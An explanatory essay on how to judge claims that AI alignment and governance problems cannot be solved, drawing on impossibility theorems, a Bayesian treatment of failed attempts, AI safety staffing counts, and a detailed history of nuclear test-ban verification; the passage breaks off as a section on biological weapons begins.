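# Claims that problems in AI alignment and AI governance cannot be solved: what they rest on and how such claims have fared

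## What an impossibility claim says and how to check one

An impossibility claim is a statement that nobody can reach some goal. Mathematics and physics contain many that have held up well, and engineers rely on them daily without giving them a thought. Research on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and on AI governance, the laws and agreements meant to steer those systems, has a number of its own. Four of them recur:

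- Governments cannot verify an AI treaty, since none of them has a reliable means of checking that the others comply.
- Nobody can understand a large AI model, since its behaviour comes out of billions of numbers that no person can read.
- Nobody can specify human values for a machine completely enough for the machine to act on them safely.
- Nobody can detect deception by an AI that is capable enough to hide it.

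If an impossibility claim is true, the people working on that problem are wasting their time, and any safety plan that assumes a solution is dangerous. If the claim is false but widely believed, few people choose to work on the problem, so it stays unsolved, which then seems to confirm the claim.

### Five meanings of "cannot"

A goal is logically impossible if reaching it would involve a contradiction. For example, nobody can find the largest whole number, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. A goal is physically impossible if reaching it would break a law of nature. A machine that does work forever without a supply of energy involves no logical contradiction, but it would violate the conservation of energy.

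Computational impossibility is a matter of counting steps. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. A billion computers, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need around 10^56 seconds to get through them, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. So nobody will find such a key by trying them all. (Somebody might still find it by a cleverer method, which is why claims of this kind are less secure than they look.)

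The remaining two kinds of impossibility, practical and political, are less strict. It is impossible in practice for a port authority to open every shipping container by hand. No law of nature prevents it and the number of steps is modest, but the port would stop working. It is politically impossible for the members of the United Nations to abolish the veto in the Security Council, because the five countries that hold it would have to ratify the change and they won't.

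These kinds of impossibility last for very different lengths of time. A logical contradiction is permanent, and a physical limit holds as long as the theory behind it does. A cheap scanner can end a practical impossibility within a few years, and a crisis or an election can end a political one in a week. It therefore matters which kind a speaker means, but speakers often don't say. People who call an AI treaty unverifiable, for example, may mean that inspectors will never get into the data centres, which is a prediction about governments, or that no instrument can detect what a chip has computed, which is a claim about physics or engineering. Evidence for one of these claims gives very little support to the other.

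### How claims slide

In 1824 the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. The proof is correct, but some fifth-degree equations are still easy to solve, such as x^5 = 32, which has the solution x = 2. A computer can also calculate the solutions of any fifth-degree equation to as many decimal places as needed.

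Abel's result is a worst-case claim that no method of a certain type works on every instance. It does not show that any particular equation is unsolvable by such a method, or that good approximations are impossible. A careless reader can conclude from it that "fifth-degree equations are unsolvable" by mistaking "not in every case" for "not in this case" and "not perfectly" for "not adequately". Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop, and readers can make the same two mistakes about his proof.

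The name of an impossibility result can suggest a stronger claim than the result itself. *Impossibility theorems in AI*, an online list kept by Mario Brcic, a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb, contains several examples. The entry on "Unexplainability" describes the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. This is compatible with a comprehensible explanation that is 99% accurate, and with a perfect explanation of other decisions. The entry on "Unpredictability" concerns precise and consistent prediction of a system's specific actions. Outcomes may still be predictable, and they are often what one wants to know. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, for example, but can predict who will win. The entry on "Unverifiability" describes a fundamental "limitation (or inability)"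 in verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of agents. Inability is a much stronger claim than limitation, and it does not hold for proofs in general, since mathematicians routinely verify them.

Critics of impossibility claims make the opposite mistake. Explaining a single circuit inside a large model refutes the claim that nobody can understand any part of the model, but not the claim that nobody can understand enough of it to vouch for its safety.

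### The Brcic and Yampolskiy survey

The fullest catalogue of formal results is *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has argued for years that people cannot control superintelligent AI. The survey collects impossibility theorems, which are proofs that certain conditions cannot all hold at once under stated assumptions, and sorts them into five groups by the mechanism that produces the impossibility.

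Deduction covers results that derive a contradiction by pure logic, usually from self-reference. Indistinguishability covers situations where two states of the world call for different responses but look identical to the observer. If burnt toast and a house fire send the same smoke to a detector, no processing inside the detector can tell them apart. Induction covers inferences from a finite set of observations to unobserved cases. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit infinitely many rules, which disagree about what comes next. In a trade-off, several desirable properties are each attainable, but no system can have them all. Intractability means that a method exists but takes too many steps.

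Sorting impossibility claims by mechanism is useful because the mechanism usually indicates how to get around the result. Better sensors can overcome an indistinguishability result but not a trade-off, where the only remedy is to give up some or all of one property. A faster algorithm might overcome intractability, unless someone has proved that none exists. The usual way around a result by deduction is to narrow the class of systems or accept slightly less than certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results in this last group rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a fairly modest claim because even bridges don't come with such guarantees.

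Brcic and Yampolskiy's table also marks each entry as proved, unproved or not rigorous, so an entry's presence in the catalogue is not evidence that it has been proved. A proof doesn't settle the matter either, since they found some of the theorems too specific to apply widely and others dependent on unstated assumptions. The catalogue is also of little use for practical and political claims, including most claims about AI treaties, because there is usually nothing to prove mathematically.

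It helps to see how one of the proofs runs. According to *Impossibility theorems in AI*, proofs in this area work by contradiction, and many of them start from the definition of a superintelligent system as one strictly more intelligent than humans. Yampolskiy's argument for unpredictability is of this type:

1. Suppose a person could predict every decision of a superintelligent system.
2. That person could then make the same decisions in the same situations.
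3. So the person would be as intelligent as the system.
4. By definition the system is more intelligent than any person, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends mostly on its definition, and its second and third steps assume that the person makes the predictions by thinking. An engineer who runs an identical copy of the program on the same input, in a sealed test, may learn what it will do without being clever. That engineer could "make the same decisions" only in the sense in which someone with a calculator can do long division. There may be good replies to this, such as that the copy may not receive exactly the same input or that the test may come too late, but these are about engineering, and the proof was supposed to hold regardless of engineering. The proof also doesn't establish how many decisions people can predict, and is consistent with their predicting 99 out of 100.

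Brcic's list ends with a warning on this point from a writer it names only as Lipton, who thinks impossibility proofs are useful. If somebody proves that no method of type X can solve problem Y, Lipton thinks the right reaction is to look harder at methods outside X: "I should not give up." But Lipton is troubled by how loosely people often treat X. They prove something about one family of methods, then rely on anecdote or personal experience to conclude that the family contains everything worth trying.

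### Five checks

There is no standard procedure for judging impossibility claims, so the following list was put together for the cases in this reference.

1. What exactly is the claim? Which kind of impossibility is it, and does it concern every case or this one, perfection or adequacy?
2. What does the argument assume?
3. Does the real problem meet those assumptions?
4. How much dedicated effort has the problem received? Dedicated effort means the people, years, money and distinct approaches that have gone into solving the problem itself, as opposed to arguing about it.
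5. Would a weaker goal do?

Arrow's theorem makes a good trial run because it is beyond dispute as mathematics and appears on Brcic's list as the best-known limit on combining what different people want. The list summarises it as showing that there is "no satisfactory way" to get a society's order of preference out of an election. The exact claim (check 1) is narrower. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take each voter's ranking of three or more options and return one consistent ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule can meet all four of these conditions: the rule accepts any combination of rankings; if everybody prefers A to B, so does the group; the group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B; and no voter is a dictator whose ranking always prevails.

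The theorem's assumptions are explicit (check 2), and real elections sometimes break them (check 3). If the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of voters gives a consistent ranking. Arrow's first condition fails in that case, because some combinations of rankings never occur. The theorem also does not cover ballots on which voters score the options instead of ranking them. Dedicated effort (check 4) is irrelevant to the exact claim, since no amount of it overturns a proof. Most countries have a weaker goal (check 5), which is for an election to pick a winner whom the losers will accept, and they have long achieved it under rules that violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. So "no satisfactory way" was too strong, or at least it relies on a demanding definition of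 "satisfactory". The theorem remains useful because it rules out any proposal for a voting rule with all four properties, whatever the details.

Each case below ends with a four-entry audit record: the exact claim, its support, the dedicated effort, and the current status.

### What failed attempts show

Most impossibility claims about AI rest on a history of failed attempts, not on a theorem that fits the real problem. How strongly do those failures suggest that the problem can't be solved?

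Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Let q be the probability, before the attempt, that the problem has no solution. Let p be the chance that the attempt would have found a solution if there was one. If there is no solution, the attempt fails for certain. If there is one, it fails with probability 1 − p. So after a failure

P(no solution | failure) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

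With even starting odds (q = 50%), this reduces to 1/(2 − p). If an attempt had a 5% chance of finding an existing solution, its failure raises the probability of impossibility from 50% to 1/1.95, about 51%. If it had a 90% chance, its failure raises the probability to 1/1.1, about 91%. An outsider would summarize both attempts as "researchers tried and failed", which omits this difference.

The table gives the probability of impossibility after a failure, for three starting points.

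| Chance that the attempt would have found an existing solution | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 53% | 91% | 99% |

A weak attempt should barely change what people believe. If they become much more confident after it, their added confidence came from something other than the evidence.

Many failed attempts, each with a small chance of success, can add up to strong evidence of impossibility, but only if they are independent. If a solution exists, forty-five independent attempts that each have a 5% chance of finding it have about a 90% chance between them, since 0.95^45 is about 0.10. If all forty-five teams use the same unworkable approach, the later failures add almost no evidence. Lipton's worry about X can be put in numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an existing solution lies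 within the family of methods everyone is trying. Then even a complete search of that family has p = 20%, and its failure raises the probability of impossibility only from 50% to 56%, however many people took part. Dedicated effort therefore includes distinct approaches as well as people and money.

The formula's weak spot is p, which nobody can measure. It is a judgement about how good the attempt was, given the tools of its time, and two informed people can differ over it by a factor of ten. The formula also treats failure as a single event. It counts a research programme that misses its goal but halves its error every two years as a failure, though most people would rightly draw a different lesson from it. Even a rough estimate of p is better than none, because anyone who points to a history of failure then has to say how hard people tried.

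### Counting effort

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public count of the people working on AI safety. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The total is about 1,100, up from the author's estimate of 400 for 2022. The author listed every organisation they found, looked at its team page, LinkedIn entries and published work, and then made what the author calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time staff.

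A headcount for one year doesn't measure the total work done over time. The analysis estimates that technical staff grew by 21% a year. If that rate had held all along, the total to the end of 2025 would be roughly 3,500 person-years, more than 60% of them since the start of 2021. The true share of recent work is probably higher, because the author's model assumes that each organisation has had its present size since its founding, which the author concedes makes the early figures too high. At the same growth rate, the technical headcount would reach about 730 in 2026.

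These numbers are probably too low. One commenter on the analysis noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current count might be too low by 50 to 100%. The author partly conceded the point, replying that the revision came partly from a change of model and partly from adding organisations to the list. The author also acknowledges that the count misses people at large companies who spend some of their time on safety.

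Newer figures each measure something different. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI, a broader category, at "only a few thousand". Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) makes a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading AI companies and concludes that these people might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the tally as about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, and notes that nobody has defined what makes a job a safety job.

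Estimates of the size of the AI safety field depend heavily on who is counted, so people can find a figure to support calling it either tiny or respectable. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 25 there, 15 in technical work and 10 in governance. Growth in the months between the two counts could explain some of this eightfold gap, but surely not most of it. The likelier explanation is that Mentat's count includes people who police misuse of a product and the other count mostly doesn't.

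*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) also counts output, measuring the share of publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that are about safety. Its author commented on a cross-posted copy that the share is measured accurately but its connection to the thing of interest is dubious. That seems right, because companies choose what to publish and a paper can represent two weeks' work or two years'.

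*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compares the field's size with other projects in its comments, using figures the author got from ChatGPT and a web search: about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme, and one, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation. These numbers vary so widely that a headcount can't simply stand in for p. Sequencing a genome was largely a known kind of work done at scale, so more people meant more progress. If specifying human values is a similar problem, 600 people is very few. If it depends on one missing idea, 600 people may be plenty, or even 60,000 might not be enough.

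These totals also don't measure the effort on any one problem. The 600 work on everything from the theory of rational agents to the security of AI systems, so a claim about detecting deception has to rest on the much smaller number who have tried to detect it. Some of the 600 have not been trying to solve the problems. The technical list includes Roman Yampolskiy, counted as a one-person organisation, who has argued that such problems cannot be solved. Proving that a problem has no solution is legitimate research and may save others a lot of trouble, but a failure to solve the problem is weaker evidence that it is unsolvable if some of the people counted were not trying to solve it.

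## The nuclear test ban: could underground explosions be detected?

Governments have argued since the late 1950s about whether a country could secretly break a nuclear test ban by exploding a bomb underground. The dispute is a good case because the sceptics put numbers on what they thought nobody could detect, and later measurements confirmed some of those numbers and contradicted others. Tests in the air and at sea are easier to detect because they give off sound, radio waves or radioactive debris that instruments can pick up far away. A bomb buried deep enough to contain its debris produces little that distant observers can detect except a tremor.

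### How seismometers detect an explosion

A seismometer is essentially a weight on a spring. When the ground moves, the weight lags behind, and the instrument records the ground's movement relative to the weight. An underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave. P-waves arrive first, and they push and pull the rock along their direction of travel. S-waves shake the rock sideways and travel about 60% as fast. Surface waves spread along the ground. If several stations record when the same P-wave arrives, analysts can work out where and when it started.

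Seismologists express the size of the P-waves as a body-wave magnitude, mb, on a scale where one more unit means waves ten times as large. Yield (Y), the energy of the explosion in kilotons of TNT, is related to it by

mb = A + B log Y.

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, gives B as 0.75 for most past tests above one kiloton, so ten times the yield adds only 0.75 to the magnitude. A, the magnitude of a one-kiloton blast, depends on the region. It is 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main test site, and 4.05 for Nevada, where P-waves travel less well.

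Detecting tremors is easier than working out which of them, if any, were bombs. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number grows roughly tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude. In 1958 seismologists had one accepted method for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes some of the surrounding rock and pulls the rest, so the ground should first move down at some stations.

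### Geneva, 1958

Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in July and August 1958, at what became known as the Conference of Experts, to work out whether instruments could detect violations of a test ban. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot of September 1957. According to Richards and Zavales's technical history of the negotiations, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), seismology was then a small field practised at a few tens of institutions, mostly with paper records that outsiders rarely saw.

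The Soviet delegation thought existing earthquake stations would be enough. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British compromise of about 170 control posts on land and ten ships, which its proposer expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. This would leave 20 to 100 tremors a year that might be bombs, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

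Sceptics attacked this remainder at once. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, a 1958 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said this meant one side would have to suspect the other of cheating two to eight times a month. The physicist Edward Teller, who had promoted the hydrogen bomb, complained that the experts had ignored deliberate evasion, and compared the problem to a contest between police and bootleggers in which the bootlegger has the advantage. US officials also had doubts. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* passed on a late-1950s assessment that the existing American system could detect underground explosions of ten kilotons or more almost every time but could not identify them as nuclear.

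### The estimates of 1959

New data made detection look much harder. In October 1958 the United States fired a series of underground shots in Nevada called Hardtack II. Only two produced seismic records good enough to judge the Geneva system by. From these, American seismologists concluded that the first movement of the ground was harder to read than they had thought, and that far more earthquakes resembled an explosion of a given size. In January 1959, US negotiators told Soviet negotiators that the system's threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions.

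Richards and Zavales compared Romney's figures with what seismologists later established.

| Quantity | Romney's figure, about 1959 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide, per year | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a dense global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kt | 10 kt in Nevada, 2.5 kt in eastern Kazakhstan |
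| Earthquakes per year in the USSR and China that look like a 5 kt explosion | 100 to 500 | about zero |

Every one of these errors made a ban look harder to police. That could suggest bias, and the historian Kai-Henrik Barth found in *Physics Today* in 1998 that scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data. But two usable explosions were also very little evidence to go on, and the optimists of 1958 had relied on one. Some of the bad news was real, too. Background noise often hides the first movement of the ground, so the only accepted way to identify an explosion turned out to be very unreliable. When the United States fired a three-kiloton device called Gnome in New Mexico in 1961, analysts estimated its depth at about 130 km, but it had gone off at about 350 metres. Under the inspection rules that the Soviet Union was proposing, Gnome would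 have passed for an earthquake.

### Muffling a bomb

In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, proposed a way to evade detection that seemed to defeat any seismic network. When a bomb touches the surrounding rock, much of its energy melts and crushes the rock, which makes large seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in a big enough cavity, the rock bends and springs back, and most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas in the cavity. Latter called this decoupling and calculated that it could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. At that factor, a 300-kiloton bomb in a cavity would produce the same signal as a one-kiloton bomb touching rock, and only the very largest tests would be detectable.

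Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, and Latter presented the theory to the Soviet delegation. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". After several meetings they conceded that it was sound in theory but doubted that anyone could make it work. Both judgments proved right. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 reduced the signal by a factor of less than 300. The only nearly complete nuclear trial, the American Sterling shot of 1966, took place in a salt cavity left by an earlier and much larger explosion. The cavity reduced the signal of the 0.38-kiloton device by a factor of about 70, compared with the 125 predicted just before the shot.

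Larger bombs are harder to muffle. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off eight to ten kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across at Azgir in Kazakhstan, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the blast. The National Research Council estimates that the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 12 to 15, while computer models adjusted to fit the Sterling test gave 50 to 65. The cavity was too small to fully decouple a bomb of that size. The volume needed for full decoupling is proportional to the yield, and five kilotons in salt 900 metres down needs a sphere about 73 metres across. An evader would have to dig that cavity, keep it from collapsing and hide it.

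### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators tried leaving small tests out of the ban. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold a month later but wanted a moratorium on all tests below it and no quota of on-site inspections (visits by foreign or international inspectors to a place where a violation may have occurred). Neither side knew that magnitude 4.75 would correspond to 2.5 kilotons at the future Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, so the limit would have restricted Soviet testing far more than the Americans supposed.

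Over the next three years the dispute shrank to a number. The United States began by asking for twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union, which said the West would use them for spying, offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy asked for eight to ten and Khrushchev offered two or three. Washington then came down to seven, Moscow stayed at three, and there the matter stuck. (The same two numbers came up in talks in January 1963 about unmanned seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the two disputes are easy to confuse.)

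By 1962 American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. If there were twelve, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random, three inspections would have a 25% chance of reaching the right place and seven would have a 58% chance. If a country ran one such test a year for three years, the chance of at least one visit to the right place would be 58% with three inspections a year and 93% with seven. The difference between three and seven is real, but a government deciding whether to cheat might find even the lower risk too high. These figures are favourable to the inspectors, because they assume that seismologists locate the event correctly and that the team recognises a test site when it gets there.

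By the early 1970s, seismology had improved enough that almost no Soviet earthquakes resembled a five-kiloton explosion, which would have made the quarrel pointless at these yields. Nobody could have known that in 1963. Kennedy also had reason to doubt that the Senate would approve a complete ban, whatever number of inspections the two sides agreed on. In July 1963 the negotiators settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Five nuclear powers and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the following three decades.

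### What the research money bought

In January 1959, soon after the Hardtack results came in, the White House asked a group led by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner how much the Geneva system could be improved without more manned posts. This Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) thought that decoupling would reduce a signal about tenfold, not three-hundredfold, and that unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. It also recommended unprecedented spending on basic seismology.

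Before 1960 American seismology had received about $700,000 a year in national support. The Berkner panel outlined a programme costing about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Congress appropriated the seismology money. Most of the work went ahead under Vela Uniform, the seismic branch of Project Vela at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. It included a worldwide network of about 125 standardised stations, which also gave geologists much of the earthquake data behind the theory of plate tectonics. Other Vela researchers found that lowering a seismometer into a deep borehole made it five to ten times as sensitive.

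Seismologists solved most of the identification problem by comparing two kinds of wave. Explosions produce relatively weak surface waves. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues at Columbia University compared 35 explosions with more than a hundred earthquakes whose short-period regional waves were the same size, and found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Seismologists turned this into a routine test by plotting surface-wave magnitude against body-wave magnitude, which puts earthquakes and explosions on separate lines. Later work showed that 90% of events above magnitude 4.5 were too deep or too far out at sea to be bombs, and that comparing the waves could identify the rest. By 1971 the method had also worked below magnitude 4 in Nevada.

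Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963. They estimate that it would have been about ten times better than that with the Geneva network of 170 posts, which was never built. The 1959 claim therefore rested on a very weak attempt, in the previous section's sense, involving a few dozen institutions, two good data points and one method of identification that didn't work. The money arrived partly because the first answer was so discouraging, and partly because the United States needed to know about foreign tests with or without a treaty.

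### The 150-kiloton limit and the experiment of 1988

In 1974 the two superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions that large were easy to detect, so the dispute moved to measuring their yield, which the difference between Kazakhstan and Nevada complicated for years. A legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would register about magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula would convert that to about 510 kilotons, making it look as if the Soviet Union had far exceeded the limit. American officials did correct for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction too small. The treaty remained before the Senate through the Reagan years while people argued about Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The seismologist Lynn Sykes, interviewed for Columbia University's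 *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, blames the resistance to seismology on "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at the defence research agency that had funded so much of it.

Private citizens helped to break the deadlock. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with Soviet scientists to put seismometers near the Kazakh test site. *Listening for the bomb* examines how the US government reacted. In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Each team had a cable in a hole close to the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushed the cable. How fast it was crushed showed the yield, which both sides could compare with the seismic estimate. The governments agreed new verification rules and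 ratified the treaty in 1990.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, conclude that the renegotiation changed attitudes about Soviet compliance and showed how people could misuse technical arguments for a political purpose, in this case to keep testing. Their reading is partisan in one respect, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. But the technical question had an answer, and measurements taken close to two explosions did much to settle it.

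### Detection thresholds today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the US Senate rejected it in October 1999. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), worry that monitors might miss small or concealed tests contributed to the rejection. The treaty's organisation in Vienna has built most of its International Monitoring System anyway. The design has 170 seismic stations and 151 others that detect sound in the air or ocean or sample the air for radioactive material. Radioactive xenon is particularly useful because it can seep out of the ground for weeks after an explosion and shows that the explosion was nuclear.

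The National Research Council's committee judged in 2012 that the system's primary seismic stations could detect a magnitude 3.8 event anywhere on Earth with 90% probability, and a magnitude 3.4 event in Asia, Europe and North Africa. In hard rock that carries waves well, these magnitudes correspond to explosions of 220 and 90 tons. Stations within about 1,600 km can monitor smaller explosions, partly because they pick up high-frequency waves that help to distinguish them from earthquakes. The committee put the limit for such regional monitoring at around 20 tons, and about 5 tons for some closely watched test sites. Seismologists easily detected North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009.

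A government that wanted to cheat would want the chance of detection to be as low as perhaps 10%, which means reducing the yield by a further factor of about three. It would also have to escape detection on every test in a series. If each test has a 90% chance of going undetected, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three tests and 35% for ten. The table gives the committee's estimates of the largest explosion, in kilotons, that would have only a 10% chance of detection.

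| Monitoring | No cavity | Cavity in hard rock | Cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations within about 1,600 km | 0.006 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.4 |
| Distant stations, for Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America | 0.04 | 0.7–1.4 | 2.5 |
| Distant stations, for other regions | 0.09 | 1.8–3.6 | 6.2 |

The cavity columns are theoretical. The salt figures assume that a cheater could repeat Sterling's factor of 70 with a bomb several times larger, which experience doesn't support, and as of 2012 nobody had tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock. The committee concluded that evasion was credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and only up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored places. Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) replied for the sceptics in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that defence experts with technical knowledge still disagreed.

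### Very small tests and the allegations of 2025 and 2026

Some nuclear tests are still too small to detect from a distance. A hydronuclear test has a nuclear yield of less than 2 kg of TNT by the traditional American definition and up to 100 kg by the Russian one. The National Research Council calls such tests "essentially impossible to detect by any known remote techniques", and thinks that even monitors stationed at the site might miss them. During the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, US laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments, which were allowed because Eisenhower had ruled that they were not weapon tests.

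The latest accusations concern explosions in or near this range. According to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026), only North Korea is known to have tested since 1998, and its last test was in 2017. In November 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were testing in secret. In early 2026 the US government accused China of secretly testing in June 2020 and decoupling the explosion to weaken its seismic signal. China called the charge "entirely unfounded", according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026). *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that by September American diplomats had raised very low-yield tests with China in confidential talks. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* (Rombach and Wirth), a German institute's paper on the accusation, treats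 it as unconfirmed.

The 2012 figures can't settle the case, but they do limit how large a test China could have expected to hide. Its test site at Lop Nor has no thick salt deposits, so a decoupled test there would have needed a cavity in hard rock, where 100 to 200 tons is about the most that would have a 90% chance of escaping detection by stations in the region. A larger test would have been more likely to be detected. The muffling is still poorly understood, and the committee recommended new experiments on it in 2012. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

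On-site inspectors might resolve a dispute of this kind, but they have no right to visit until the treaty is in force. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, reports a practice inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries.

### How much doubt is acceptable

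In 1959, people were asking whether a network could tell a five-kiloton explosion from an earthquake, and measurement has settled that question. No one has found a way to detect a nuclear yield of a few kilograms from a distance, and perhaps no one ever will. Whether a ban is "verifiable" when tests that small can go undetected is a different sort of question, which depends on what a cheater would gain and how much uncertainty a government will tolerate.

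The 2012 committee found no significant advantage for a country in tests below one ton, though it thought they might help Russia maintain its weapons. Someone who accepts that can call the treaty verifiable in every way that matters, but someone who thinks a treaty should ban only what its parties can detect will call it unverifiable, and will be right about the smallest tests. The negotiators created this difficulty in 1996 by choosing a limit of zero, which no instrument can confirm. A one-kiloton limit would have been far easier to check, but it would have allowed small nuclear explosions, and most governments wanted none.

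Richards and Zavales trace the confusion to early 1958, when the White House asked a panel of technical experts under Bethe both what a monitoring system could detect and whether a ban would be in the American interest. The panel included no diplomats or political scientists. Opponents could then attack the political judgement by disputing the seismology, and they did so for decades.

### Audit record

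- Exact claim: around 1960, that no monitoring system the two sides would accept could reliably tell underground tests below about 20 kilotons from earthquakes, and that a cavity could hide much larger ones. The claim today is that the smallest nuclear tests escape all remote detection.
- Support: for the early claim, one underground test in 1957, two usable ones in 1958 and a theoretical calculation of decoupling. No theorem was involved. For the present claim, the faintness of the signal from a contained explosion of a few kilograms.
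- Dedicated effort: very little before 1959. Afterwards about $18 million a year for American seismology, up from $0.7 million, a network of about 125 stations, and research that continues after more than 65 years. The approaches included seismic arrays, boreholes, comparison of wave types, sampling for radioactive gas and measurement at the test site.
- Present status: the early claim is false. Seismologists can detect ordinary underground explosions above about 0.2 kilotons almost anywhere, and decoupling is credible only up to a few kilotons. The claim about the smallest tests still holds, and the treaty that would ban them is not in force.

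## Biological weapons and fissile material: two bans called unverifiable

American officials have said that nobody can effectively verify a ban on biological weapons or a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, meaning the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Instruments in other countries can record the shaking from an underground nuclear test, but a tank of anthrax bacteria gives off nothing that crosses a border, and a uranium enrichment plant gives off very little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has been in force since 1975 without any inspection system. After more than thirty years, governments have barely begun to negotiate the ban on producing fissile material.

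### Why biological weapons are hard to find

The convention lets members grow dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. An inspector who finds a tank of anthrax bacteria therefore has to work out what it is for. The inspector can learn little from the equipment, because vaccine makers and weapon makers use the same kind.

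Stocks can also be tiny. A bacterium that divides every half hour doubles 48 times in a day, so with unlimited food and space, a single cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would grow into about 280 grams. Real production is slower, but a government could still destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a vial afterwards.

In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator on the subject, contrasted biological weapons with chemical weapons. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can list and visit each one. Almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and the list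 keeps changing. Companies also have secrets to protect. Competitors can work out the size of a company's market from a plant's total capacity, and may learn from its layout how the company keeps costs down.

### What inspectors found in the Soviet Union and Iraq

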